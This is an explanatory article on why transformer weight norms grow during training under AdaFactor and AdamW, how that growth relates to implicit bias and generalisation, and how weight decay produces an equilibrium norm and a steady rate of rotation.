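# How parameter norms grow during transformer training, and what that does to generalisation

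## Weights, norms and why training prefers some solutions

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. What it computes depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that start out random. A procedure called an optimiser adjusts them in small steps until the network's predictions fit a set of examples. The weights tend to get bigger during this training. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) documented the growth in T5, a language model from Google, and in several smaller transformers, and argued that it affects the kind of solution training reaches.

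The usual measure of the parameters' overall size is the parameter norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. A network with only two parameters, 3 and 4, has norm √(9 + 16) = 5. Doubling both gives (6, 8), with norm 10. Dividing the parameters by their norm gives their direction, which is (0.6, 0.8) both before and after doubling because it depends on the proportions between parameters and not on their overall size. Researchers write θ for the full list of parameters, ‖θ‖ for its norm and θ/‖θ‖ for its direction. They also use this measure for single weight matrices, where it is called the Frobenius norm.

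### Many ways to fit the same data

A large network can fit its training data in many ways, most of which fail on new data. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) gives the best-known demonstration. It reports training standard networks on images with random labels, so that a ship might be labelled "frog", without changing any settings. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, but on new images they were wrong 90% of the time, the same as guessing among ten classes. Networks of the same kind do well on new images when trained on the true labels, even though they evidently could memorise those too.

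Training can also lead to either of two sensible rules. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, and both rules give the same result for every question in the training data. They differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the second gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The team repeated the training with 50 random seeds (a seed fixes a run's random choices), and every network scored 100% on new sentences of the familiar kind. On sentences that separate the rules, the networks whose behaviour had settled scored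 either 100% or 0%. The mix of training sentences affected how likely each outcome was, but with a varied mix the outcome depended on the seed.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found a similar split among 270 small transformers that had to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Every string to be accepted had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and nested properly, while every string to be rejected failed on both counts. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy. On strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers but bad nesting, some networks counted the parentheses and others checked the nesting.

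The training loss, which measures how badly a network predicts, also doesn't pick out the better solutions. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 transformers on statements about the geometry of cities, varying only the seed. The final losses were within 5% of one another. The networks were then trained on a new task, computing angles between lines that join cities, and their accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of cities ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Of the 27 runs with the lowest original loss, only 2 were among the 15 that generalised best. These are all small networks trained on artificial tasks, so applying the result to large language models is an extrapolation, though a plausible one.

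### Inductive bias and implicit bias

A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Engineers choose part of this bias deliberately, and that part is called explicit. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) includes in it the design of image networks, which treat an object the same way wherever it appears, and weight decay, which regularly shrinks the weights during training. Implicit bias is the part that comes from the optimiser, with no explicit penalty in the loss.

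The implicit part seems to matter a good deal. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn recount in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) that the random-label experimenters also trained networks on true labels without weight decay or two other common safeguards against overfitting. These networks still generalised well, only slightly worse than those trained with the safeguards.

Training can favour one solution over others that fit the data equally well, even when nothing in the loss function specifies which to choose. Suppose a model has two weights and its only training example requires that w₁ + w₂ = 2. The pairs (2, 0), (5, −3) and (1, 1) all fit. Gradient descent from (0, 0) can end only at (1, 1), because both weights affect the error equally and so change by the same amount at every step. This is the solution with the smallest norm, 1.41 compared with 2 for (2, 0). More generally,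 in linear regression with at least as many weights as examples, gradient descent from zero provably finds the smallest-norm solution that fits the data.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object to inferring that a model will generalise well because it is simple, where simple means having a small norm. Classical learning theory has theorems about classes of models. If a learner must choose from a class with little freedom to fit arbitrary data, its error on the training data will probably be close to its error on new data. But Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that ties the low norm of an individual model to generalisation. A link may still exist, but someone has to establish it for the case at hand, and Rudoler and colleagues note that rigorous work on implicit bias has mostly covered simple settings such as linear or shallow networks.

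### Why a larger scale lowers the loss

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. With two possible tokens and logits of 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.881 and 0.119. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the first token is correct, the loss is 0.127.

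Doubling the logits from (2, 0) to (4, 0) leaves the network's prediction unchanged but lowers the loss to 0.018. At (8, 0) the loss is 0.0003. It never reaches zero, so larger logits can always lower the loss further on examples the network already gets right, and larger weights are an easy way to get them. When the prediction is wrong, larger logits raise the loss. If the second option had been correct, doubling would have raised the loss from 2.13 to 4.02.

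Training therefore pushes logits up indefinitely only where a network can get every training example right. Theorists have studied which direction the growing weights approach in this case, under the name of margin maximisation. In ordinary text, the same words can continue in several ways, so a network that puts nearly all its probability on one continuation incurs a high loss when another appears.

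### How training moves the weights

The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate α, and subtracts the result from the weights:

θ ← θ − α · gradient

In practice the optimiser computes each gradient on a small random batch of examples, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A tiny gradient produces a tiny step.

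With Adam, the optimiser from which most language-model training descends, this is no longer so. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep two running averages for every weight, m for its recent gradients and v for their squares, and move the weight by

α · m / √v

Adam changes each weight by αm/√v at each step, where α is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's gradient and v is a running average of the squared gradient (apart from a correction for the first steps and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). Multiplying all gradients by 100 makes both m and √v 100 times larger, so the step stays the same. A weight with a steady gradient of 0.01 therefore moves as far as one with a steady gradient of 100. Both move by about α, for which Kingma and Ba suggest 0.001. The steps do get smaller when gradients keep changing sign from batch to batch, because m then averages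 out towards zero and v does not. But a shrinking gradient alone does not stop the weights moving, and this matters for anything that depends on how far they travel.

Weight decay counteracts norm growth. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, describe it as multiplying every weight by 1 − λ at each step, where λ is a small number, alongside the usual update. Under plain SGD, this is equivalent to adding a penalty proportional to the squared norm to the loss. The two methods differ under Adam, which divides the penalty's gradient by √v along with the rest of the gradient, so weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than the others. Their variant, AdamW, applies the shrinkage separately and at the same rate for all weights.

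*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of AdamW that shrinks every weight at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times λ, and gives 0.1 as the typical λ for large language models. At a learning rate of 0.0003, each step takes 0.003% off every weight. With no other updates, the weights would halve in about 23,000 steps, which is short compared with a long training run.

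### Where size matters inside a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a stack of similar blocks. Each block updates a vector, a list of numbers, for every position in the text. Most of the weights are in matrices that multiply these vectors, and doubling a matrix doubles its output. Whether this changes the model's final output depends on the operations that follow.

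The scale of the weights matters a great deal in attention. One matrix turns each position's vector into a query and another turns it into a key. The product of one position's query with another's key is an attention score, and a softmax over the scores determines how much information the position takes from each of the others. Doubling both matrices multiplies the scores by four, so scores of (1, 0), which split attention 73 to 27, become (4, 0), which split it 98 to 2. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large products push the softmax into a region where its gradients are extremely small, and therefore divided the scores by the square root of the number of entries in the key. This divisor is constant, so it does not hold the scores down if the weights grow later.

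Each block also has residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The norm of a weight matrix therefore affects how much its layer contributes relative to earlier layers.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a vector and divides by the standard deviation, so (1, 3) and (2, 6) both become (−1, 1). Multiplying the whole weight matrix in front of it by a positive number therefore doesn't change its output, as *Layer Normalization* (2016) points out. A loss that stays the same under such a multiplication is called scale-invariant. RMSNorm, a simpler method from *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), skips the subtraction, and its output is also unchanged when the weights are multiplied this way.

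A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters by c multiplies its output by c^k, for some fixed k. For example, a feedforward network with two weight matrices, no biases (added constants) and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has k = 2, because doubling all its weights multiplies its output by four. Its predictions stay the same while its logits grow, so the loss falls where those predictions are right, as in the example of the doubled logits.

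The norm can mislead as a measure of simplicity, because different weights can compute the same function with different norms. In the same network, multiplying the first matrix by 10 and dividing the second by 10 leaves the function unchanged. If each matrix is a single weight of 1, this raises the norm from 1.41 to about 10.

Real transformers fit neither definition exactly. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) treats exact scale invariance as a strong idealisation, which biases, residual connections and the last, unnormalised layer all break. Merrill and colleagues proved that one common transformer design without biases is approximately homogeneous with k = 1 up to its final vectors, and that the error vanishes exponentially as the norm grows. The two properties are compatible because scale invariance concerns one matrix before a normalisation, whereas homogeneity concerns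 all parameters at once, including the learned multipliers that rescale the vectors after each normalisation.

### Which solution, or only how fast?

If every matrix in a network were scale-invariant, norm growth alone could not change the network's predictions. It would still affect learning, because an update of a given size turns a large vector less than a small one, as *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (2024) explains. A perpendicular step of length 1 turns a vector of norm 5 by about 11 degrees and a vector of norm 10 by about 6. Norm growth would therefore act like an automatic decrease in the learning rate.

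Some evidence suggests that weight decay affects which solution a network learns, as well as how fast it learns. In Li and colleagues' parentheses experiment, all one-layer networks trained with weight decay learned to count parentheses. Some of those trained without it used a cruder rule, but only on unfamiliar strings that had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and were badly nested. They accepted these strings if they began with an opening parenthesis and rejected them otherwise. The effect was not consistent across depths, since weight decay favoured nesting in two-layer networks and counting in three-layer ones. Weight decay also changes the whole course of training, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the norm.

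Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue more broadly that the choice of optimiser affects which solution training reaches as well as how quickly it gets there. When they trained small networks on several versions of a digit-recognition task in turn, the networks forgot less of the earlier versions under Shampoo, an optimiser that takes account of how weights interact, than under SGD or AdamW. If they are right, speed and outcome may be hard to separate, since a network whose weights change direction faster or slower can reach a different solution. Does norm growth change which solution training finds, or only how fast training finds it?

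## How the norm grows, and why

T5-base, the version of T5 that Merrill and colleagues studied, has about 220 million parameters. Of its 24 blocks, 12 form an encoder, which reads the input, and 12 form a decoder, which writes the output. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) describes how Google trained it. Training took 524,288 steps, each on roughly 65,000 tokens of web text, with 15% of the tokens removed for the network to fill in. The optimiser was AdaFactor, a relative of Adam. Its learning rate was 0.01 for the first 10,000 steps and 1/√t at every later step t, falling to about 0.0014 by the end.

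Merrill and colleagues made the first careful measurement of norm growth in such a model, using 104 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) about 5,000 steps apart. They counted only the weights of the encoder, whose 12 blocks hold about 85 million of the model's 220 million parameters. The norm grew in proportion to √t, so training four times as long doubled it. A square-root curve fitted the measurements almost perfectly, with an R² of 1.00 to two decimals. The norms of later layers grew faster than those of earlier ones, but each grew in proportion to √t.

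They also measured the cosine similarity between each checkpoint and the one before (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). It approached 1, which they took as a sign that the direction settles. This doesn't quite establish that, because a random walk in many dimensions, where each step points in a new random direction, would show the same trend. Its norm also grows as √t, and the similarity between its positions at an earlier step s and a later step t is about √(s/t). That gives 0.71 for steps 5,000 and 10,000, and 0.995 for steps 500,000 and 505,000. Yet the walk's direction never settles, since it turns by about 45 degrees every time the number of steps doubles. Comparing T5's parameters halfway through training with those at the end would be a better test.

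The norm also grows in models other than T5 and without AdaFactor. Merrill and colleagues used AdamW with its default settings to train language models with 38 million parameters, trying two placements of layer normalisation. They trained on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and on the Penn Treebank, which consists mostly of newspaper text. The norm grew in every model.

### Adding lengths or adding squares

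How fast the norm grows depends on the length of the training steps and on the angle they make with the weights. If a step δ changes the weights from θ to θ + δ, the squared norm becomes

‖θ + δ‖² = ‖θ‖² + 2 θ·δ + ‖δ‖²

The middle term equals 2‖θ‖‖δ‖ times the alignment, which is the cosine of the angle between the step and the weights. When the alignment is 1, each step adds its length to the norm, whereas when it is 0, the step is at right angles to the weights and adds its squared length to the squared norm. Merrill and colleagues call these cases aligned and misaligned dynamics. If the norm starts at 100, then 10,000 steps of length 1 raise it to 10,100 in the aligned case but only to √(10,000 + 10,000), or about 141, in the misaligned case.

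Even a slight alignment between the step and the parameter vector makes the norm grow much faster. At a norm of 100, a right-angled step of length 1 adds only 0.005 to the norm. A step of the same length with an alignment of 0.15 adds 0.155, about 30 times as much. An alignment of just 0.005 doubles the growth. In general, the outward part of a step contributes more than the right-angled part once the alignment exceeds half the ratio of step length to norm.

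### Which way the steps point

Homogeneity provides one argument that training steps align with the weights. If a homogeneous network gets every training example right, the gradient always pushes the weights away from the origin, and theory predicts that the steps eventually point in the same direction as the weights. Examples that the network gets wrong push the weights towards the origin.

Transformers are homogeneous only approximately, which Merrill and colleagues define as follows:

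|f(x; cθ) − c^k f(x; θ)| ≤ exp(−Ω(‖θ‖)) for every c ≥ 1

Here f(x; θ) is the network's output for input x, and Ω(‖θ‖) stands for something that grows at least in proportion to the norm. The proof leaves out biases and tracks the power k through the network. The embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, are weights themselves, so they have power 1. Multiplying by a weight matrix adds 1, which gives queries, keys and values power 2 and attention scores power 4. Softmax removes the dependence on scale almost entirely, because once one score is well ahead of the others, scaling them all up hardly changes the result. The attention weights therefore have power 0, their product with the values has power 2, and the output matrix raises this to 3. Layer normalisation resets the power to 0, and its learned multipliers bring it back to 1. (The published proof mistakenly gives the product with the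 values power 1, which is harmless because the normalisation resets the power.) The feedforward layer works out the same way.

The residual connection then adds the block's input, which also has power 1, so the sum has power 1. The same argument applies to the next block, and so to a network of any depth.

The last step depends on where the normalisation sits. Merrill and colleagues assume that each layer computes x + LN(f(x)), where LN is layer normalisation and f is the attention or feedforward operation. They call this design pre-norm. In the post-norm design, LN(x + f(x)), the sum mixes a term of power 1 with a term of power 3 before normalisation, so the proof fails. It fails for the same reason in x + f(LN(x)), which is what most researchers mean by pre-norm and what T5 uses. The theorem therefore doesn't cover T5, whose growth it was meant to help explain. Merrill and colleagues did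 find that individual transformer layers scaled in much the same way with biases as without them.

There are also reasons to expect updates to be nearly perpendicular to the weights. If rescaling a matrix doesn't change the loss, the gradient is exactly perpendicular to that matrix, and plain gradient descent can only make the matrix larger. Adam and AdaFactor rescale the gradient weight by weight, so their updates may be slightly off perpendicular. On ordinary text, a network is often wrong about the next token, so the pushes toward larger and smaller weights partly cancel. And in a space of 85 million dimensions, a random step is nearly perpendicular to the weights, with a cosine typically about 0.0001.

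When Merrill and colleagues measured the alignment in their small models, it rose to about 0.15 early in training and then fell towards 0. These values clearly rule out full alignment. It is harder to tell whether the later growth came from steps at right angles to the weight vector, because an alignment that looks like zero on a graph may still be too large to ignore. If a step is a hundredth as long as the weight vector, an alignment of 0.02 contributes four times as much growth as the right-angled part.

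### Where T5's square root comes from

Merrill and colleagues derived the √t law for T5 from right-angled steps whose length is proportional to the learning rate times the norm. Their derivation drops the constant of proportionality, which turns out to set the exponent. Suppose each step has length c·η·‖θ‖, where η is the learning rate, and η = 1/√t. If the steps are at right angles to the weights, then

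‖θ‖² after the step = ‖θ‖² · (1 + c²/t)

Each step adds about c²/t to the logarithm of the squared norm. These additions sum to roughly c² log t, so the squared norm grows as t to the power c² and the norm as t to the power c²/2. This is √t only if c is close to 1, so a derivation of √t growth also has to establish the value of c. Between steps 10,000 and 524,288, the norm would grow 1.6-fold with c = 0.5, 7.2-fold with c = 1 and about 2,700-fold with c = 2.

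The constant c comes from AdaFactor's design. Like Adam, AdaFactor (Shazeer and Stern, 2018) divides each gradient by an estimate of its typical size. To save memory, it computes this estimate from one running average per row and one per column of each matrix, whereas Adam keeps one per weight. The root mean square of the resulting update (the square root of the average squared entry) should be close to 1 when the estimates are up to date, and AdaFactor scales the update down if it exceeds 1. It then multiplies the update by the learning rate and by the root mean square of the matrix's own weights. The length of a step is therefore c times the learning rate times the norm of the matrix, where c is close to 1.

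T5 almost certainly used this relative scaling. Its schedule, the smaller of 0.01 and 1/√t, is exactly the one Shazeer and Stern recommend for relative steps. T5X (2023), the successor to T5's original code, also scales steps by parameter size unless the user turns this off. It includes an optional cap on the scale factor to help keep parameters from "growing without bound".

Such a cap is needed because right-angled steps with c = 1 would have multiplied the norm by about e^26, or roughly 200 billion, if T5's learning rate had stayed at 0.01 throughout. The √t curve thus follows from right-angled steps, AdaFactor's relative scaling and the chosen schedule. A different schedule would have produced a different curve, so the √t curve isn't evidence of a general law for transformers.

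Other combinations also produce a square root. If the steps have constant length and are at right angles to the weights, the norm grows as √t whatever that length is, because every step adds the same amount to the squared norm. This is roughly the situation under Adam with a constant learning rate. The table gives the long-run growth for three kinds of step:

| Length of each step | Steps along the weights | Steps at right angles |
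|---|---|---|
| constant | t | √t |
| proportional to 1/√t | √t | √(log t) |
| c‖θ‖/√t, as in T5 | e^(2c√t) | t^(c²/2) |

Fully aligned steps can therefore also give √t growth, if their length falls as 1/√t and doesn't depend on the norm. This means the angle can't be inferred from the curve alone, though knowing the optimiser as well narrows it considerably. With T5's relative steps, a constant alignment of 0.001 from step 10,000 onwards would have made the final norm 3.5 times larger than right-angled steps alone would. An alignment of 0.15 would have made it about 10^81 times larger. T5's steps must therefore have been very nearly perpendicular to its weights for most of training. They could still have had a slight outward alignment that faded as 1/√t, since that would raise the exponent only a little and could make up for a c somewhat below 1.

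AdaFactor's rule also predicts that every layer grows by about the same factor, which fits the layers' parallel √t curves. The rule does not explain why later layers had larger multipliers.

### Growth under AdamW

Most language models since T5 have used AdamW, whose steps don't scale with the weights. In *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics*, Ding (2026) directly measured what makes the weights grow under AdamW. The main experiment trained a model with the design of Pythia-70M, EleutherAI's 70-million-parameter language model, from random weights. Training ran for 20,000 steps on Wikitext-103, a larger collection of Wikipedia articles, with a peak learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.01. EleutherAI had published checkpoints from throughout Pythia-70M's training, but training afresh gave Ding access to Adam's running averages, which published checkpoints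 usually lack.

For a weight matrix W, the change in the squared norm at each step is, to a very close approximation,

−2η W·u + η²‖u‖² − 2ηλ‖W‖²

where u is Adam's update m/√v, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. Ding calls the three terms alignment, injection and decay. Alignment and injection are the cross term and the squared step from the formula above, and decay is the shrinkage. The terms left out came to less than 0.001% of the total. The table shows each term's share of the sum of their absolute sizes, for the attention output and feedforward matrices together:

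| Step | Root mean square weight | Alignment | Injection | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.021 | 93.1% | 4.7% | 2.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.031 | 93.1% | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| 2,500 | 0.045 | 92.1% | 4.5% | 3.4% |
| 5,000 | 0.066 | 88.7% | 4.3% | 7.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.084 | 78.9% | 3.7% | 17.5% |
| 20,000 | 0.087 | 49.9% | 1.5% | 48.6% |

Alignment contributes most while the weights are growing, but by the end decay nearly cancels it, so the norm is close to its equilibrium. Over the first 5,000 steps, alignment's share stayed between 88% and 94% across four random seeds. The share was almost the same in a network built like Llama, Meta's family of language models, and similar at two other learning rates. Removing the 0.1% of weights that contributed most lowered it only from 93.8% to 93.4%, so a few extreme weights weren't responsible for the high share.

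Adam's momentum produces nearly these numbers from noise alone, so they don't necessarily contradict the account of right-angled steps. Ding instead interprets alignment as the learning signal, a consistent push along the weights, and injection as noise. With Ding's settings, the running average m keeps nine tenths of its old value at each step and adds a tenth of the new gradient, so each step largely repeats the one before. If the gradients of successive batches are unrelated, the dot product of a step with the step i places earlier is, on average, 0.9^i times the squared step length. The weights already include all these earlier steps, so the dot product of a step with the weights averages 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 times the squared step length. Alignment is twice this dot product and injection is the squared step length, so noise alone makes alignment 18 times as large as injection,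 close to the ratio of about 20 that Ding measured during the rise.

The speed of the growth also suggests that gradient noise drives it. If the gradients are unrelated noise of steady size, Adam adds about η² to the average squared weight at each step, where η is the learning rate, with or without momentum. At a learning rate of 0.001, that is 0.000001 per step. Between steps 1,250 and 5,000 in Ding's run, the average squared weight rose from 0.00096 to 0.00436, or by 0.0000009 per step. This is almost exactly the rate expected from noise, since the learning rate had begun to fall by then. Between steps 250 and 1,250, though, the growth was only about half as fast as expected from noise.

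So a large alignment share under AdamW doesn't show that the loss is pushing the weights outwards. The same problem affects the alignment of 0.15 in Merrill and colleagues' small models. With momentum of 0.9, noise alone produces an alignment of nine times the ratio of step length to weight norm, so steps one sixtieth as long as the weight vector would be enough to produce 0.15. T5X leaves momentum off by default, as Shazeer and Stern recommend, so this problem probably doesn't affect the argument about T5.

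Noise doesn't fully explain Ding's run. By step 20,000 alignment was 33 times as large as injection, well above 18, which suggests that the gradients themselves had some outward pull by then. Measuring the angle between the weights and the raw gradient, before any averaging, would show whether they did. In an early version of their paper, Merrill and colleagues encouraged teams training large models to record the product of weights and gradient.

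Ding also examined EleutherAI's published Pythia checkpoints for models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters. Their weights grew until between steps 20,000 and 50,000, then shrank towards a stable level. The final weights were 1.14 to 1.27 times as large in deeper layers as in shallow ones. T5 showed a similar pattern under a different optimiser, so the cause may be the architecture or the task, though neither study identifies it.

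### How the training text affects growth

How much the weights grow depends on the training text. Ding took a Pythia-70M checkpoint trained on the Pile, a mixture of 22 kinds of text, and continued training it on Wikipedia articles alone. The typical size of its weights grew 2.6-fold, to well above its highest level on the Pile. If gradients were only noise, the change of text should have hardly mattered, because Adam divides each gradient by its own typical size. The Wikipedia text differed from the Pile in several ways, including how often the model saw the same passages, so this experiment doesn't show which difference was responsible.

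A follow-up changes one property at a time. Ding (2026), in *Data Predictability Shapes Weibull Weight-Scale Growth in Transformer Training*, started from Wikipedia text and shuffled a growing share of the token positions within each sequence. Shuffling destroys the link between a token and the next while leaving the tokens themselves in place. Ding measured the damage as the average uncertainty about the next token for someone who knows only the one before it. In the intact text this was about 6.2 bits, equivalent to guessing among some 73 equally likely tokens. In fully shuffled text it was 8.0 bits, equivalent to 256. (The second figure is too low, because the sample was too small to show how unpredictable the shuffled text really is, but the same method applied to every version.)

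Ding then continued training Pythia-70M on each version for 8,000 steps. The more predictable the text, the more the weights grew. The measure of growth was the increase in the squared weight scale, where the scale comes from fitting a standard statistical curve, the Weibull distribution, to the absolute sizes of the weights. For practical purposes it is the root mean square weight divided by 1.23. The increase followed

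C₀ + C₁ · (8.0 − D)^0.59

where D is the uncertainty in bits and C₀ and C₁ are constants fitted separately for each learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.0003, C₀ was 0.000076 and C₁ was 0.000062. The formula then gives an increase of about 0.00016 on intact text, roughly twice what remains when the previous token offers no help. That remainder is an extrapolation, since the main analysis stopped at 60% shuffling.

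To test the formula, Ding predicted the growth at each level of shuffling from a fit to the other six levels, and the predictions were off by 5.7%. The formula describes the general trend better than individual runs, since it accounts for about 82% of the variation within a single learning rate. A small Llama-style network had a curve of the same shape but a steeper slope, though Ding trained only one network of each design at each level.

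Ding attributes C₀ to noise and the rest to alignment, reasoning that predictable text makes the gradients of successive batches agree more. This is plausible, and such agreement would carry the weights further than a random walk. The effect of learning rate fits this explanation less well, because a pure random walk would make C₀ grow with the square of the learning rate, but it grew with a power of about 1.55. That estimate comes from only four learning rates, two of them with a single seed.

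The formula greatly overestimates norm growth on computer code. Code has an uncertainty of only 5.3 bits, lower than any version of the Wikipedia text, so the formula predicts very large growth. The error was more than five times the typical error on shuffled text. The formula worked well on C4, a collection of ordinary web text. Ding suspects that code is predictable mainly because it repeats itself, which might give a network less to learn. Text that Ding deliberately made repetitive also produced less growth than predicted. Ding's explanation is still a guess, because only one natural collection departs from the formula.

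All these networks were small, and their training ended long before weight decay could shrink the weights much. At a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.01, weights that received no other updates would take about 230,000 steps to halve, but these runs lasted 8,000.

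## How weight decay halts the growth

Weight decay shrinks large weights by more than small ones, but AdamW's updates don't get bigger as the weights grow. If the updates are mostly noise, they add about the same amount to the squared norm whatever its size. The norm therefore levels off where decay removes as much as the updates add, at a value called the equilibrium norm. A short calculation gives this norm and the number of steps needed to approach it. Many experiments run for fewer steps than that.

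### The balance point

With learning rate η, weight decay λ and update u, AdamW replaces a weight matrix W at each step with

(1 − ηλ)W − ηu

Suppose that u is always at right angles to W and always has the same length U. By Pythagoras, the squared norm S then obeys

S(t+1) = (1 − ηλ)² · S(t) + η²U²

At equilibrium S stops changing. Calling this value S* and collecting terms gives

S* · (2ηλ − η²λ²) = η²U²

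The term η²λ² is tiny in practice, and dropping it leaves

S* = ηU² / 2λ

Without momentum, each entry of Adam's update has a typical size of 1, so U² equals the number of weights in the matrix. Dividing S* by that number gives the average squared weight, and the root mean square weight at equilibrium is therefore

√(η / 2λ)

With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, this is √0.005, or about 0.07. It does not depend on the starting weights or the size of the gradients.

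The gap between S and S* is multiplied by (1 − ηλ)² at each step, so about 14% of this gap in the squared norm remains after 1/(ηλ) steps, here 10,000. By then, weights that started at 0.02 would have reached 0.066. Without weight decay, they would have reached 0.10 and would still be growing. Doubling either η or λ halves the time needed to approach equilibrium, but doubling η raises the equilibrium norm by 41%, while doubling λ lowers it by 29%.

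### What momentum changes

Momentum breaks the right-angle assumption, because each step overlaps with earlier ones, as in Ding's run. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, work out the correction. Writing β for the momentum setting and α for 1 − ηλ, the recursion becomes

S(t+1) = α² · S(t) + η²U² · (1 + 2αβ / (1 − αβ))

At β = 0.9, the last bracket is about 19. But averaging the gradients also removes much of their noise, which reduces U² by a factor of (1 + β)/(1 − β), also 19. The two effects cancel, so the typical weight is still √(η/2λ). Using the smaller U without the correction would give 0.016 instead of 0.07.

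Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, reach the same result with a shorter derivation. They add up everything a single gradient contributes to later updates. If gradients are noise, this total is perpendicular to the weights on average, even though the individual steps are not.

This distinction helps explain an experiment that seems to contradict the derivation. In *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*, Chou (2025) trained a small image transformer with a version of AdamW that cancels the norm growth from the part of each step at right angles to the weights. The norm hardly changed, and accuracy was 77.15%, compared with 77.45% for ordinary AdamW. Chou concludes that it matters little whether updates are at right angles to the weights, and that a stable norm requires only that updates eventually become independent of the weights. The result matches the momentum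 calculation. At β = 0.9, the squared step supplies only one nineteenth of the growth, and the overlap between steps supplies the rest, so removing the squared step should lower the norm by less than 3%. Chou's assumption is more useful than the right-angle assumption because it also covers layers without normalisation, where updates need not be at right angles to the weights.

### Where real gradients depart from noise

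Wen and colleagues assume that gradients are pure noise, independent from one batch to the next and equally strong in every direction, an assumption they describe as intentionally idealised. They also assume that η and λ have been constant long enough that the starting weights no longer matter.

Kosson and colleagues tested how far real training departs from this. In a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, trained on Wikipedia text at a constant learning rate, the raw gradients had a small but consistent outward push. Ding's run lacked this measurement because momentum hid the direction of the gradients. An outward push cancels part of the weight decay, and if it cancelled a fifth, for example, the equilibrium norm would be about 12% higher. The gradients also tended to point against the running average of earlier ones, which noise would not do. The formula's predictions were still reasonably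 close, and they were closer for an image network whose layers are exactly scale-invariant.

A steady push would make a weight grow far larger than noise does. Suppose the loss always pushes one weight in the same direction, so that its update is 1 at every step before scaling by the learning rate η. The weight stops growing when the decay, ηλ times the weight, equals η, which happens at 1/λ. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, derives this balance between update and decay for any optimiser of this kind. At λ = 0.1 the limit is 10, over 100 times the 0.07 that noise produces, and it doesn't depend on the learning rate. Weight decay therefore bounds the norm even when the steps are aligned with the weights, but the bound is so high that it is little use for predicting where a real network will settle.

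Changing the learning rate η alone would therefore test which kind of growth dominates. Wen and colleagues changed both η and λ, training one language model with η = 0.002 and λ = 0.2 and another with η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1. The noise formula predicts that the second model's weights will be twice as large, and the query and key matrices they examined had roughly twice the norm. But the limit for a steady push, 1/λ, also doubles, so these runs can't separate the two explanations.

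### Rotational equilibrium

Once the norm has settled, updates still change the direction of the weights. Kosson and colleagues call this state rotational equilibrium, because each step turns the weights by the same angle on average. Under AdamW the angle, in radians, is

√(2ηλ · (1 − β) / (1 + β))

With learning rate η = 0.001, weight decay λ = 0.1 and momentum β = 0.9, a layer's weights turn by about 0.19 degrees per step. This rate doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, so all layers should turn at the same rate. The rates do differ between layers if the weight penalty is added to the loss, because Adam then rescales it. In an image network trained that way, they differed about 30-fold.

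Kosson and colleagues tested how much of the benefit of weight decay comes from controlled rotation by building versions of the standard optimisers that hold the norm fixed and turn the weights by the equilibrium angle from the first step. For the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on web text, the modified AdamW and ordinary AdamW both reached a loss of 3.18, while AdamW without weight decay reached 3.21. On a small translation task, the modified version scored 20.0 and ordinary AdamW 34.6 (higher is better). The weight decay there was so weak that the ordinary run never came near equilibrium, and so the equilibrium angle was much too small. After the team adjusted the weight decay, the modified version scored 34.7.

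Engineers also use the equilibrium to choose training settings. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tuning the equilibrium norm separately from the rate at which the weights change direction, by varying the peak learning rate while keeping the decay per step fixed.

### Experiments that end too early

To test whether weight decay prevents norm growth, Merrill and colleagues trained small transformers on Wikitext-2 with AdamW, using a range of constant learning rates and weight decays. They checked whether the norm had grown after one pass through the text. Large weight decays prevented growth, but the team concluded that growth is likely at PyTorch's default of λ = 0.01.

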